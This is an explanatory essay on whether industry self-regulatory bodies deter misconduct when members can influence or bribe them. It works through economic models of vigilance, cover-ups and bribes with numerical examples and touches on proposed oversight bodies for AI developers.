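# Whether industry self-regulatory bodies deter misconduct when members can influence or bribe them

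## What is an industry self-regulatory body, and how can its members influence it?

An industry self-regulatory body is an organisation, run or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and checks whether they comply. Doctors, lawyers, stockbrokers, advertisers and toy makers have worked under such bodies. Industries set them up to reassure customers and, often, to keep a government from writing stricter rules. Governments often welcome them because the industry knows its own work and pays for much of the policing. But the checkers depend on the firms they check for money, staff and information, so a member that breaks the rules has a motive to influence them and some means of doing so.

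These bodies differ in how much government backing they have. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed 23 schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) and described a continuum from pure self-regulation to ordinary government regulation. At the voluntary end, firms join and leave as they choose. One such body is the National Advertising Division in the United States, which reviews advertisements and recommends changes. If an advertiser ignores a recommendation, the Division can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency.

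A supervised body answers to a government agency that can approve, change or overturn its rules and decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the US brokers' body, in this way. Several recent proposals would copy this model for AI developers. One of them, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), identifies the model's main features as compulsory membership, industry funding and an agency that can direct or veto what the body does.

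Private certifiers fit the definition more loosely because they have clients rather than members. A firm chooses a certifier and pays it to vouch for the firm's conduct, as Enron chose and paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to audit its books. Because a certifier depends on income from the firms it checks, those firms may be able to influence it, as members can influence an association.

### Why self-regulation is common where buyers cannot judge quality

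Buyers can eventually judge the quality of most goods. They know what petrol is before they buy it, they can inspect clothes in the shop, and they learn about a wine by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts these with credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. For example, a driver who has paid for a new radiator can see that the car runs again, but never learns whether a cheap gasket would have fixed it.

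Economists use the term in two slightly different ways. In the repair case, the buyer doesn't know what they need. In other cases, the buyer knows what they want, such as organic vegetables or tuna from boats that spare dolphins, but can't tell whether they got it. Compliance with an industry standard is mostly the second kind, since the customer wants the seller to keep the standard but can't observe whether it did.

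Sellers do exploit the gap. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) collects field studies in which researchers posed as ordinary customers. One patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In undercover visits to car mechanics, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. About 45% of the taxi drivers in another study took at least a short detour, and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance. These studies cover sellers dealing with single customers, so they show how strong the temptation to cheat is, but not how well any professional body restrains it.

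An outside regulator, like the customer, sees less than the seller does. People inside the trade see more, and Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A Repeated Game of Self Regulation*, treats this knowledge as the main attraction of self-regulation. The paper observes that people tend to propose and adopt self-regulation particularly in credence-good industries. Núñez, Díaz and Vargas (2003), in *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, a model of self-regulation with corruption, cite an exception in British financial services, which regulated itself between 1986 and 2001 even though customers could eventually judge what they had bought.

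Self-regulation is attractive when outsiders know little about an industry, but their lack of knowledge also makes it hard to evaluate. If a body exposes nobody for ten years, its members may have behaved well, or it may have found breaches and concealed them, and the public record would be the same in either case. This is a large part of why so much research on the subject is theoretical.

### Deterrence, bribes and capture

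Economists define deterrence as the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which amounts to an expected punishment of $100. That would deter a firm that stood to gain $80 from a breach, but not one that stood to gain $150. Stigler offers this only as a first approximation, and it ignores factors such as people's attitudes to risk.

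Núñez Errázuriz writes the same idea as the payoff to a member of a self-regulatory body:

x − p(x, y)T

Here x is the level of misconduct, measured by what the member gains from it, and y is vigilance, the effort the body puts into looking for misconduct. The chance of discovery, p, rises with both. T is the penalty, which may be a fine, a suspended licence or the cost of compensating customers. The member chooses the x that leaves it best off, so anything that lowers p or T encourages more misconduct.

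Members can work on either factor. Suppose that they persuade the body to inspect less, so that the chance of discovery falls to one in twenty. Or suppose that inspections go on as before and a caught member settles the matter quietly for $500:

Lower chance: 1/20 × $1,000 = $50

Lower cost: 1/10 × $500 = $50

The $80 breach, which did not pay before, now pays either way.

A quiet settlement between an offender and an enforcer is bribery, which Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, define as a payment that an enforcer accepts for not reporting a violation or for reducing the sanction. Any sum between nothing and the full fine leaves both parties better off than an honest report would, so in their model every caught offender pays a bribe. If the two sides split a $10,000 fine evenly, deterrence falls by half but doesn't disappear, because the offender still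 loses $5,000. For a self-regulatory body, a bribe (usually written β in the models) is anything of value, not just money, that the body receives for not exposing or punishing a member it has caught.

Capture is a wider term than bribery and covers any state in which a checker serves the interests of those it checks, with or without a payment. Scholars disagree about how wide it should be. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term only when an industry has deliberately and repeatedly acted to push regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that merely happens to suit the industry doesn't qualify. They define capture this narrowly because they think too many scholars have inferred it just from who benefits. Núñez Errázuriz defines it so broadly that all self-regulation counts as capture, since the regulated run the regulator. Under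 that definition we can't use the word to distinguish good bodies from bad ones, and the interesting question becomes what a captured body does.

### Channels of influence

The crudest way for a member to influence the body is to bribe an inspector not to report a breach. The order of events matters, because the member pays only after the inspector has looked and found something.

Lawful fees can also act as bribes. An auditor who reports a client's breach may lose next year's contract, and so may keep quiet to hold on to it. In the AI literature, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists non-disclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business among the things that may compromise auditors hired by technology companies. It proposes having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

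Membership dues act earlier, because they set the body's budget, which limits how many inspectors it can send. In the model by Núñez and his co-authors, a body may commit to a level of vigilance in advance, for example through a budget fixed at the start of the year. Members can lower their chance of being caught by keeping that budget small, without asking anyone to overlook misconduct.

Board seats let members help write the rules. As Núñez and colleagues note, members ultimately settle a body's statutes, and where those statutes fix the penalty, members can bargain over it before anyone has done anything wrong. The OECD warns that a scheme may have to weaken its rules to win industry support, and that a few dominant firms may shape it to favour themselves. Thomas points out that membership determines who bears the costs of compliance and who gets a vote, so established firms would like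 to decide who belongs. If the board also hears disciplinary cases, members have a second opportunity for influence after a breach, though a favourable vote is a bribe only if the body or its people get something for it.

Staff on loan from member firms also mostly affect the rules. Thomas recommends such secondments for the committees that would draft technical standards for AI, because they keep expertise current, and pairs them with full-time staff who answer to the board. But the people who know enough to write a good test often come from the firms that will have to pass it. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, attributes collusion between regulators and firms mainly to this overlap of qualifications and contacts. It also conjectures that having many private regulators in a market would make collusion harder, since even a powerful firm would struggle to win over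 most of them, but it does not claim to have solved the problem.

Future jobs are harder to classify as either bribery or influence. If a firm offers an inspector a job in return for dropping a case, the job is a delayed bribe. More often, nobody offers anything, but the inspector knows who hires people with their experience, and this may affect how hard they look for misconduct. Carpenter and Moss describe a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such cases but stress that this is far from proof.

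Members can also influence a body more subtly, by controlling the information it receives. Most of what it knows about members comes from the members themselves, who decide what to record, what to hand over and how to describe it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. Nine named information management as a channel, fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues come up, and seven named cultural capture, in which officials defer to the industry's status. These counts reflect experts' concerns about government policy and don't measure how effective each channel is. None of the three channels requires a payment, and all can operate before anyone has found a breach.

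Members can also influence a voluntary body by threatening to leave. If large members leave, the body loses their dues and much of its reason to exist, and the OECD notes that low participation can make a scheme ineffective. Members can use the threat to soften a proposed rule or to stop a case. When it stops a case, it works like a bribe, because the body keeps a member in return for its silence, though the member need not pay anything beyond its usual dues. The threat is much weaker when membership is compulsory, and strongest against a certifier whose clients can hire a competitor.

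The timing of influence affects deterrence. A member that pays a bribe after being caught still loses money, and a body that profits from bribes must keep finding breaches to collect them. Influence over the rules or the budget removes both effects. It can reduce the number of acts that count as breaches and the number of people looking for them, and the member pays nothing more when it commits a breach.

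### Captured against honest, and captured against none

People who say an industry has captured its regulator may mean that the regulator deters less misconduct than an honest one would, or that it deters less than having no regulator at all. The second claim is much stronger and needs separate evidence.

In a worked example from Polinsky and Shavell, corruption among public law enforcers removes about half of their deterrent effect. The enforcers detect 11% of offences, each carrying a $10,000 fine. If they are honest, they deter any offence worth less than $1,100 to the offender. If they are corrupt, caught offenders pay bribes of $7,000 instead of the fine, and the enforcers also extort money from innocent people, which makes innocence less of an advantage. The threshold then falls to $539, still well above the zero it would be with no enforcers. However, the example holds the detection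 rate at 11% throughout, whereas a self-regulatory body chooses how hard to look for misconduct. These figures alone therefore can't show whether such a body deters more than having none.

Carpenter and Moss make the same distinction. They call capture weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholesale replacement. They judge capture by its results, not its motives, so a regulator could act entirely in the service of the industry and still count as weakly captured if its regulation left the public better off. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much less so, based mainly on evidence from American government agencies, and they object to writers who go straight from finding capture to recommending abolition.

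Carpenter and Moss take "none" to mean the world without the captured regulation. But industries sometimes create a body to head off a law, and then the realistic alternative may be a stricter regime. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising against seeking repeal of the act behind the new federal railroad commission, arguing that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter proves only what one interested observer expected, but it describes how a weak body could be worse than none if it takes the place of a better one.

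*Can self regulation work?* (Nunez 2007), by the economist behind the models above, uses a single model to compare a self-regulatory body that takes bribes with an honest one and with no self-regulation. Where an honest body would gain reputation by exposing a member, the member can bribe the body to cover up the fraud and go unpunished. Even with bribery, though, there is more vigilance and less fraud than there would be without self-regulation.

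## Why would a body expose its own members?

When a self-regulatory body exposes a member, customers learn that someone in the industry has been cheating, so it seems odd for the industry to fund this. The usual explanation is that customers trust a body more once they have seen it catch someone. The economist Javier Núñez modeled this explanation in *A model of self-regulation* (2001) and found "scant incentive" for a body to monitor or expose its members, even though the model excludes bribery. In 2003, Núñez and colleagues restated the model as a benchmark for comparison with a corrupt body.

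The body in this model cares only about its reputation. Núñez Errázuriz, in *La autorregulación como concepto regulatorio*, defends this assumption by arguing that it would be risky to base self-regulation on the hope that such bodies care about consumers for their own sake. He also points out that the self-regulatory bodies in British finance had legal immunity for their regulatory work, which he takes to confirm that reputation was their main motive. The immunity suggests that they weren't motivated by fear of lawsuits, but it doesn't rule out other motives, such as professional pride or a wish to keep the government out.

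### The players and their moves

The model has a body, one member, and a group of identical customers who buy a credence good. Vigilance is first set at random to be either cheap or costly for the body, which might depend on how efficiently it monitors or how it is organised. The body and the member know which it is, but customers know only the probability, λ, that vigilance is cheap.

The body then chooses its vigilance, y, and the member chooses its level of misconduct, x. They may choose at the same time, or the body may go first if it can commit in advance. The body finds the misconduct with probability p(x, y). If it does, it must decide whether to tell the public. Customers see either an exposure or silence and revise their opinion of the body in response.

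As in the previous section, the member's payoff is x − p(x, y)T. The penalty T is fixed, because a body rarely decides on its own how severe a punishment will be. A caught member suffers this penalty whether or not the public hears about it. In this model, an "honest" body is one that can't take bribes, but it may still punish a member in secret.

Núñez and colleagues assume that each extra unit of vigilance raises the chance of finding misconduct by less than the one before, while each extra unit of misconduct raises it by more. They also assume that a member that has done nothing wrong can't be caught or framed. Under these assumptions, a member increases its misconduct until a little more would add as much to its expected penalty as to its gain. Vigilance deters misconduct because the member reaches that point at a lower level of misconduct when the body is more vigilant.

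The body's own payoff, when nobody can bribe it, is:

p(x, y)eR + bₙW − cy

Here e is 1 if the body exposes what it finds and 0 if it covers it up, and c is the cost of a unit of vigilance. W is the value to the body of being thought vigilant, meaning the difference between what it would earn if customers were sure that its vigilance was cheap and what it would earn if they were sure that it was costly. Customers care about this because a body that can look for misconduct cheaply will look harder, and its members will cheat less. After silence, customers believe with probability bₙ that they are dealing with the vigilant kind of body. After an exposure, they believe it with probability bₑ. The reputation gain is the difference between the two beliefs, multiplied by W:

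R = (bₑ − bₙ)W

The body gains by exposing a member it has caught if R is positive, but does better to keep quiet if R is negative. R also determines whether the body looks for misconduct at all, because the model gives it no other reward for finding any. Núñez and colleagues assume that W is positive, which favours self-regulation, since a body with no reason to be vigilant when a good name is valuable would hardly have one when it is worth nothing.

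### A strict body or a rotten industry?

Let us call a body with cheap vigilance strict and a body with costly vigilance lax. Suppose that a strict body catches its member with probability pₛ, that a lax one does so with probability pₗ, and that both expose everything they find. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

bₑ = λpₛ / (λpₛ + (1 − λ)pₗ)

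bₙ = λ(1 − pₛ) / (λ(1 − pₛ) + (1 − λ)(1 − pₗ))

Exposure improves the body's reputation only if pₛ is larger than pₗ, that is, only if strict bodies catch their members more often than lax ones do. They may not, because vigilance has two opposing effects on detection. It uncovers a larger share of misconduct, but it also deters members, which leaves less to uncover. Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, treat this ambiguity as central to the model. An exposure may come from a strict body that looks hard, or from a lax body whose members cheat so much that even a careless inspector finds something. Customers can rationally draw either conclusion, depending on which effect is stronger.

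The algebra shows the same thing. If we write subscripts for rates of change, the total effect of vigilance on detection, once the member has adjusted, is:

dp/dy = p_y − (p_x · p_xy) / p_xx

The first term is the gain from looking harder for misconduct, and the second is the loss from having less of it to find. Núñez and colleagues assume that all of these quantities are positive, so the result can be positive or negative.

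### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative and don't describe any real industry. Suppose that p = √y·x² (up to a maximum of 1), that the penalty T is 1, and that misconduct can't exceed 0.5. The member then gains x and expects to lose √y·x². It does best by choosing x = 1/(2√y), or 0.5 if that is smaller. Now compare a strict body whose vigilance is 25 with a lax one whose vigilance is 6.25:

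| | Strict body | Lax body |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance (y) | 25 | 6.25 |
| Member's misconduct (x) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The strict body catches its member half as often as the lax body does, because the strict body's member halves its misconduct from 0.2 to 0.1. Had misconduct stayed at 0.2, the strict body would have caught the member with probability 0.20, twice the lax body's rate. Detection depends on the square of misconduct, so halving misconduct cuts that probability to 0.05.

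Suppose that customers think the two kinds of body equally likely. Out of 1,000 strict bodies and 1,000 lax ones, 50 strict and 100 lax bodies would expose a member. So an exposure lowers the probability that a body is strict from 1/2 to 1/3. The silent bodies would number 950 strict and 900 lax, so silence raises that probability slightly, to about 0.51. The reputation gain is negative:

R = (0.333 − 0.514)W ≈ −0.18W

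A body that expects this reaction will cover up whatever it finds, whether it is strict or lax. If it never exposes anyone, it gains nothing from catching members, so it has no reason to pay for inspections. Vigilance falls to zero and misconduct rises to its maximum of 0.5, five times its level under the strict body. Customers would have been better off welcoming the exposures, although their reaction was reasonable given what they knew.

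If the detection rates were swapped, so that the strict body caught its member 10% of the time and the lax body 5%, exposure would raise the believed probability that the body is strict to 2/3, and R would be about +0.18W.

### What the model predicts

Núñez and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing only its own behaviour and customers' beliefs fit what the players do. They find that an equilibrium with no vigilance, a cover-up and the maximum misconduct always exists, however valuable a good reputation is. If neither kind of body looks for misconduct, customers would learn nothing from an exposure about which kind of body made it. R is then zero, so neither kind has a reason to start looking.

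This argument needs an assumption about how customers would react to an exposure they never expected, since Bayes' rule doesn't apply to events with zero probability. Núñez and colleagues assume that customers would think both kinds of body equally likely to have exposed a member by mistake. Lima and Núñez use a simpler version of the model, designed for a laboratory experiment, in which vigilance and misconduct are fixed in advance. When the strict body is more likely to find misconduct in this version, a strict preference for covering up is possible only if customers would take an unexpected exposure as a sign of a lax body. Lima and Núñez admit that such beliefs may seem peculiar, but the standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria don't rule them out.

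The cover-up is the only equilibrium unless total detection rises with vigilance. If it does, there is at least one other equilibrium, in which both kinds of body look for misconduct and voluntarily expose what they find. The strict body looks harder and its members cheat less, but even the lax body's members cheat less than they would if nobody were looking. A single exposure doesn't prove that a body is strict, because lax bodies also expose members, though less often. The cover-up equilibrium still exists as well, so an industry capable of honest self-regulation could remain stuck with a body that neither looks for misconduct nor exposes it, because customers expect nothing else.

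The worked example meets the condition for a unique cover-up only when vigilance is above 1. Below that, the member commits the maximum misconduct anyway, so a more vigilant body finds more. A body with vigilance of 0.01 would catch its member only 2.5% of the time, half as often as the strict body in the table. If customers suspected that the lax body was that inactive, an exposure would raise their belief in a strict body to 2/3. An exposure therefore makes customers more likely to think the body is strict if the alternative is a body that hardly inspects, but less likely if the alternative is a moderately active body, which would have had more misconduct to find.

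### How often does detection rise with vigilance?

Núñez and colleagues regard this as an uncommon case. We can see why by assuming that vigilance and misconduct affect detection separately, so that p = g(y)h(x). The member chooses x so that g·h′·T = 1, where a prime marks a rate of change. If vigilance goes up a little, the member has to reduce x to keep this equation true:

dx/dy = −g′h′ / (g·h″)

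Substituting this into the total change in detection gives:

dp/dy = g′h + g·h′·(dx/dy) = g′ · [h − (h′)² / h″]

Since g′ and h″ are positive, detection rises with vigilance only if:

h·h″ > (h′)²

This condition is hard to satisfy. In the worked example h is x², so the left side is 2x² and the right side is 4x². Every other power of x also fails, because xⁿ would require n(n − 1) to exceed n². An exponential function gives exact equality, so detection has to increase faster than exponentially as misconduct grows. The function h(x) = exp(x²) − 1 satisfies the condition, but only when x is above about 1.12. With that function, exposure would be good news in an industry with a lot of misconduct and bad news in one with little.

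The condition requires that misconduct respond only weakly to vigilance. In the example, going from the lax body to the strict one cut misconduct from 0.2 to 0.1. If it had fallen only to 0.15, the strict body would have caught its member about 11% of the time and the lax one 10%, and exposure would have slightly improved a body's reputation. This is awkward for self-regulation, because a body gains most from exposing members when its vigilance changes their behaviour least, and exposure damages its reputation when vigilance strongly deters misconduct.

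In the separable case, diminishing returns to vigilance can't by themselves change whether more vigilance raises or lowers detection, because the function g drops out of the condition. This case doesn't support Núñez and colleagues' suggestion that detection is more likely to rise with vigilance where vigilance is already high, on the grounds that its first units deter the most. The chance of being caught starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate with misconduct, so at the member's chosen level it can't be more than x/T. Detection must therefore fall if vigilance reduces misconduct almost to nothing.

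All of this depends on the model's assumption that customers consider how often each kind of body would find misconduct and how members respond to being watched. Real customers may do something simpler, such as treating any scandal as bad or any punishment as reassuring.

### Bad apples

Customers may also be unsure about the members rather than the body. Núñez Errázuriz describes a second version of the model for this case, with at least two members who may be more or less inclined to cheat. Exposing one of them could improve the reputation of the rest, because the body has found and removed the member who cheated, or damage it by suggesting that they are all alike.

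The effect of exposing a member on reputation depends on how similar customers think the members are. If customers see the members as a homogeneous group, they think less of all of them when one is exposed. If they think each member's honesty is independent of the others', they learn nothing about the rest, and exposure has no effect on reputation. The body gains only if customers believe that the members' characters are inversely related, so that finding one dishonest member makes the others more likely to be honest. Núñez Errázuriz finds it hard to think of reasons for believing this and easy to think of reasons why members of the same trade would resemble each other.

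Politicians nevertheless use the bad-apple argument. President Ricardo Lagos of Chile used it in October 2000, during a scandal over severance payments at state companies. Núñez Errázuriz interprets this as an attempt to persuade the public that the problem was not widespread.

The argument is weaker still if the body has caught several members. Exposing all of them would leave customers with few other members to turn to, so the body may prefer to expose some and protect the rest. Customers can anticipate this, and will then have less confidence in the members the body didn't name.

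### When customers can punish the body over time

In both versions, customers try to work out what kind of body or members they are dealing with, and nobody thinks about future dealings. A body that expects to deal with the same customers for decades might behave better. Núñez Errázuriz examined this possibility in 2000 with a repeated game in which customers know exactly what the body is like but can't see how hard it works. They pay it well as long as they hear of no misconduct, and pay it less once they do.

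Voluntary exposure never pays in this game, since it can only cause customers to withdraw their money. The body may still have a reason to be vigilant, because the misconduct that it discovers may leak. If vigilance reduces misconduct enough, there will be fewer discoveries and so fewer leaks. In the simplest version, customers never trust the body again after a leak, and the body chooses between high and low vigilance. It chooses high vigilance only if the extra cost per period, c, satisfies:

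c < (πH − πL) · γδ(pₗ − pₛ) / (1 − δ(1 − γpₗ))

Here πH is what the body earns per period while customers trust it, πL is what it earns per period once they stop trusting it, γ is the chance that a discovery leaks, and δ is the weight the body gives to the next period compared with this one. pₛ and pₗ are the chances of discovery under high and low vigilance.

Suppose the detection rates are 0.05 and 0.10, as before, δ is 0.9 and γ is 0.5. The body will then choose high vigilance only if it costs less than about 16% of the difference between πH and πL. That limit would be about 4% if only one discovery in ten leaked. If customers could observe vigilance directly, the limit would be 90%.

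Núñez Errázuriz identifies five conditions for vigilance. The body must care enough about its future income, vigilance must cost little compared with the income at stake, and leaks must be reasonably likely. Vigilance must also reduce the total chance of discovery, and the reduction must be large enough. Even if all five hold, an equilibrium with no vigilance and maximum misconduct remains possible, because a body that customers already distrust has no reputation to protect.

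In the repeated game, a body is vigilant only if its vigilance leads to fewer discoveries, because it loses when discoveries leak. The condition in the 2001 model was the opposite, because there the body gained from announcing what it discovered. So in the worked example, where exposure damages the body's reputation, the body might still be vigilant in the repeated game, but it would hide everything it found.

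The threat also works only if customers behave rather strangely. They must punish the body for any leak, even though in equilibrium they know it was vigilant and the leak was bad luck, because otherwise it would have no reason to be vigilant. Núñez Errázuriz considers letting customers judge the body on its record over several periods instead. But a body that had just had a leak would then work harder to avoid another, so customers should pay more after a scandal than before it, which he finds implausible.

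The body might want leaks to be more likely, because it earns more in the long run if customers trust it than if they expect the worst. It can't credibly promise to expose its members, since once it has found misconduct it will always prefer to hide it. But it could open its books, or give an outsider such as a public agency access to its files. Núñez Errázuriz leaves open how credible these commitments would be in practice.

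He also suggests, as conjectures for later research, some reasons for exposure that his models leave out. Officials within a body might compete for promotion, so whoever uncovered a case would benefit even if the body didn't. Where an industry has several bodies, each might expose its own members before a rival did. Members with a personal reputation to lose would fear exposure as well as the formal penalty, so the threat of exposure would be a useful deterrent, though it isn't clear that members would believe it.

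### A more favourable model

Chaserant and Harnay (2011), in *Reputation on a credence good market*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They study professions such as law and medicine, in which practitioners have their own reputations and also share in the profession's. Some practitioners always do good work, some always do bad work, and the rest are opportunists who do good work only if it pays.

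Clients learn a little about each practitioner by word of mouth. The more often a practitioner has cheated, the more likely a client is to have heard about it. A client who has heard goes elsewhere, but the practitioner loses only that client for one period. The profession is better informed than the clients, and it permanently strikes off any member it finds cheating, at no cost to itself. Clients can see for free who is still a member, so they know whom the profession hasn't caught yet.

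The price that clients will pay depends on how likely they think they are to get good work. Suppose that 30% of practitioners are always good, 10% are always bad and 60% are opportunists, and that on average someone who does bad work has an even chance of keeping a clean record. If good work is worth 1 to a client and bad work nothing, clients will pay about 0.95 when the opportunists behave well and about 0.46 when they cheat. (These shares are illustrative too.) The difference is what makes membership worth keeping. An opportunist does good work if:

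k/(1 − δ) ≤ δPA

where k is the extra cost of good work in each period, δ is again the weight on the next period, P is the price and A measures the chance of being caught at some future date, with later dates counting for less. Having a profession that expels cheats increases A, because it notices more than clients do. It also raises P, because fewer of the people with clean records are cheats. Chaserant and Harnay therefore conclude that good work is more likely in a self-regulated profession than in an unregulated market.

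In this model, the high incomes of professionals are partly what keeps them honest, since a practitioner who is struck off loses that income for good. Critics of self-regulation often regard the same incomes as the profits of a cartel. But high prices depend on most practitioners already behaving well. If clients expect bad work, they pay little, membership is worth less, and opportunists have less reason to behave. For some values of k, both outcomes are stable, so a profession can get stuck with low quality, much as the bodies in Núñez's models can get stuck with no vigilance.

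The two sets of models differ mainly in what happens after the body catches a cheat. In Núñez's, the body chooses whether to reveal the case, and the difficulty comes from that choice. In Chaserant and Harnay's, expulsion is automatic. They argue that the profession as a whole has an incentive to expel cheats, because a good collective reputation raises everyone's price, but they don't model the decision in any particular case, and they leave the choice between disclosing cheating and covering it up to future research. Clients in their model also don't think any worse of the profession when it expels someone, because they already know what proportion of practitioners are good, bad or opportunistic.

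If the profession could quietly keep the cheats it caught, its better information would no longer protect anyone. Members would have only their clients' word of mouth to fear, as in an unregulated market, and membership would no longer show that a practitioner had passed any test. The favourable result therefore depends on the profession having bound itself to expel the people it catches, for instance through a disciplinary tribunal that it doesn't control.

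## What changes when a caught member can pay for silence?

In the models so far, a body could hide what it found but couldn't take a bribe for doing so. A caught member has good reason to offer one, because the member would lose T if penalized, while the body gives up only R by keeping quiet. Núñez and colleagues add bribery to the 2001 model. After the body finds misconduct, and before it decides whether to tell the public, it can negotiate a bribe, β, with the member. Customers still see only an exposure or silence.

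### The bargain

A bribe has to prevent both public exposure and private punishment, since the body can impose either or both. Núñez and colleagues assume that a body can't take the bribe and expose the member anyway, because naming a member publicly without punishing it would bring the body a legal or reputational loss larger than either W or T. A bribed body therefore keeps quiet and imposes no penalty. They call this impunity, although the member has still paid the bribe, β.

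The member won't pay more than T, because it could accept the penalty instead. The body won't take less than R, because it could expose the member instead. If R is zero or negative, the body gains nothing from exposing anyone, but it can still impose the penalty, so the member will pay something to avoid that. The outcome depends on which of the two quantities is larger:

If T > R: a cover-up, no penalty, and a bribe between R (or zero, if R is negative) and T

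If T ≤ R: exposure, the full penalty, and no bribe

If the penalty would cost the member $10,000 and exposing the member would be worth $4,000 to the body, any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off. If exposure were worth $12,000 to the body, the member would rather take the penalty than pay a bribe that large.

Núñez and colleagues leave open where in this range the bribe will fall. In the model of public law enforcement by Polinsky and Shavell, the two sides divide the gain according to their bargaining power. If there is no risk that anyone discovers the deal, an enforcer who would have earned a reward r for reporting the offender receives a bribe of:

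b = r + s(f − r)

where f is the fine and s is the enforcer's share of the gain. The reputation gain does for a self-regulatory body what the reward does for a police officer. With an even split, the body in the example would receive $7,000.

A member that is short of money can usually still make a deal. If it can raise more than R, it pays a bribe nearer the bottom of the range, and only a member that can't match R faces exposure. Núñez and colleagues suspect that a member could also bargain the bribe down if the body didn't know how much the member could afford. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this lack of information can also prevent a deal, since an enforcer who overestimates an offender's wealth may insist on more than the offender can pay.

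### Why a harsher penalty can lead to bribery

A harsher penalty makes members willing to pay more for silence, but it doesn't make exposure more valuable to the body. R can't exceed W, so once T is larger than W, every caught member will pay a bribe. If exposure damages the body's reputation, any penalty at all leads to bribery. Núñez and colleagues therefore see a trade-off, because lowering the penalty to prevent bribes encourages misconduct. Only a penalty of zero would rule out bribery, and they dismiss that as unrealistic.

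A higher penalty can strengthen deterrence even when it leads caught members to pay bribes. Suppose that R stays at $4,000 while the penalty rises from $3,000 to $10,000. Before the change, the body exposed a caught member, which lost $3,000. Now the member pays a bribe of more than $4,000 instead. Being caught costs the member more, and the body earns more from each discovery, so it has more reason to look for cheating. Members should cheat less, but customers no longer hear about those who do.

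R may change, however, because it depends on what customers expect. If bodies normally expose what they find, and strict bodies find more, customers will count silence slightly against a body, which makes exposure look better by comparison. If every body takes bribes, customers learn nothing from silence. In the previous section's example, where the strict body catches its member 10% of the time and the lax one 5%, exposure is worth about 0.18W to a body if customers expect honesty, but about 0.17W if they expect cover-ups. If those detection rates stayed fixed, a penalty between the two figures would allow either outcome, and customers would get whichever they expected. Núñez and colleagues likewise find that an honest equilibrium can coexist with a corrupt one, even in industries where detection rises with vigilance.

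### Two opposing effects on misconduct

Bribery gives the member less to fear from discovery and the body more to gain from it. When an honest body discovers misconduct, the member loses T and the body gains R, but a member who bribes the body instead pays it β, which is less than T and more than R. The member's smaller loss encourages misconduct, while the body's larger gain encourages vigilance, which discourages misconduct.

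Núñez and colleagues find that where an honest body would gain from exposing misconduct, misconduct under a bribed body can be higher, lower or the same. The result is clear only when the bribe is close to R. Misconduct is then higher, because the body has no more reason to investigate than an honest body has, while the member pays less than the full penalty. The bribe could be this low if the member is the stronger negotiator or can't afford much.

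The worked example from the previous section shows how much depends on the size of the bribe. The chance of detection is again √y·x² (capped at 1), the penalty is 1, and misconduct can't exceed 0.5. Suppose each unit of vigilance costs the body 0.001, and the body and the member choose at the same time.

If there is no body, nobody looks, and misconduct is 0.5. The same is true of an honest body that would lose reputation by exposing a member. A body that takes bribes increases its vigilance until another unit would bring in no more than it costs, which means that βx²/(2√y) = 0.001. The member increases its misconduct until a little more would add as much to its expected bribe as to its gain, which means that 2β√y·x = 1. Combining the two gives:

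x³ = 0.001/β²

The bribe is squared because it counts twice, as the member's cost and as the body's reward. If the bribe is 1, as large as the penalty, misconduct is 0.1 and vigilance is 25, the same as for the strict body in the previous section. If vigilance cost 0.008 per unit instead, misconduct would be 0.2 and vigilance 6.25, the same as for the lax body. So two bodies that wouldn't inspect at all if they were honest will inspect to collect bribes.

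| Arrangement | Vigilance | Chance of detection | Misconduct | Body's income after costs | Member's gain after bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No body, or an honest one with R negative | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bribe of 1 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Bribe of 0.5 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| Bribe of 0.25 | 16 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0.25 |
| Bribe of 1, vigilance set in advance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.249 | 0.25 |

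When the bribe falls from 1 to 0.5, misconduct rises to about 0.16. The body searches harder because there is more to find. The formula stops working when the bribe reaches 0.25, because the chance of detection can't go above 1. The member then does best to commit as much misconduct as it can. The body finds all of it, and the member pays the bribe every time, something like a licence fee, and keeps half of its gain. Misconduct is as high as it would be with no body.

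The body's income rises as the bribe gets smaller, since members cheat more and the body catches them more often. Members also keep more, so both sides would like a low standard bribe, though customers would be worse off. But a body that has just caught someone will ask for as much as it can get, so the two sides would have to settle the amount beforehand. They could do this by writing a low penalty into the body's statutes, since no member will pay a bribe larger than the penalty.

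To compare a bribed body with an honest one that does inspect, suppose that an outsider pays the body 0.5 for every exposure. (Customers wouldn't supply this reward in the example, because exposure makes them think less of the body.) For an honest body, the equation becomes:

x³ = 0.001/(R × T)

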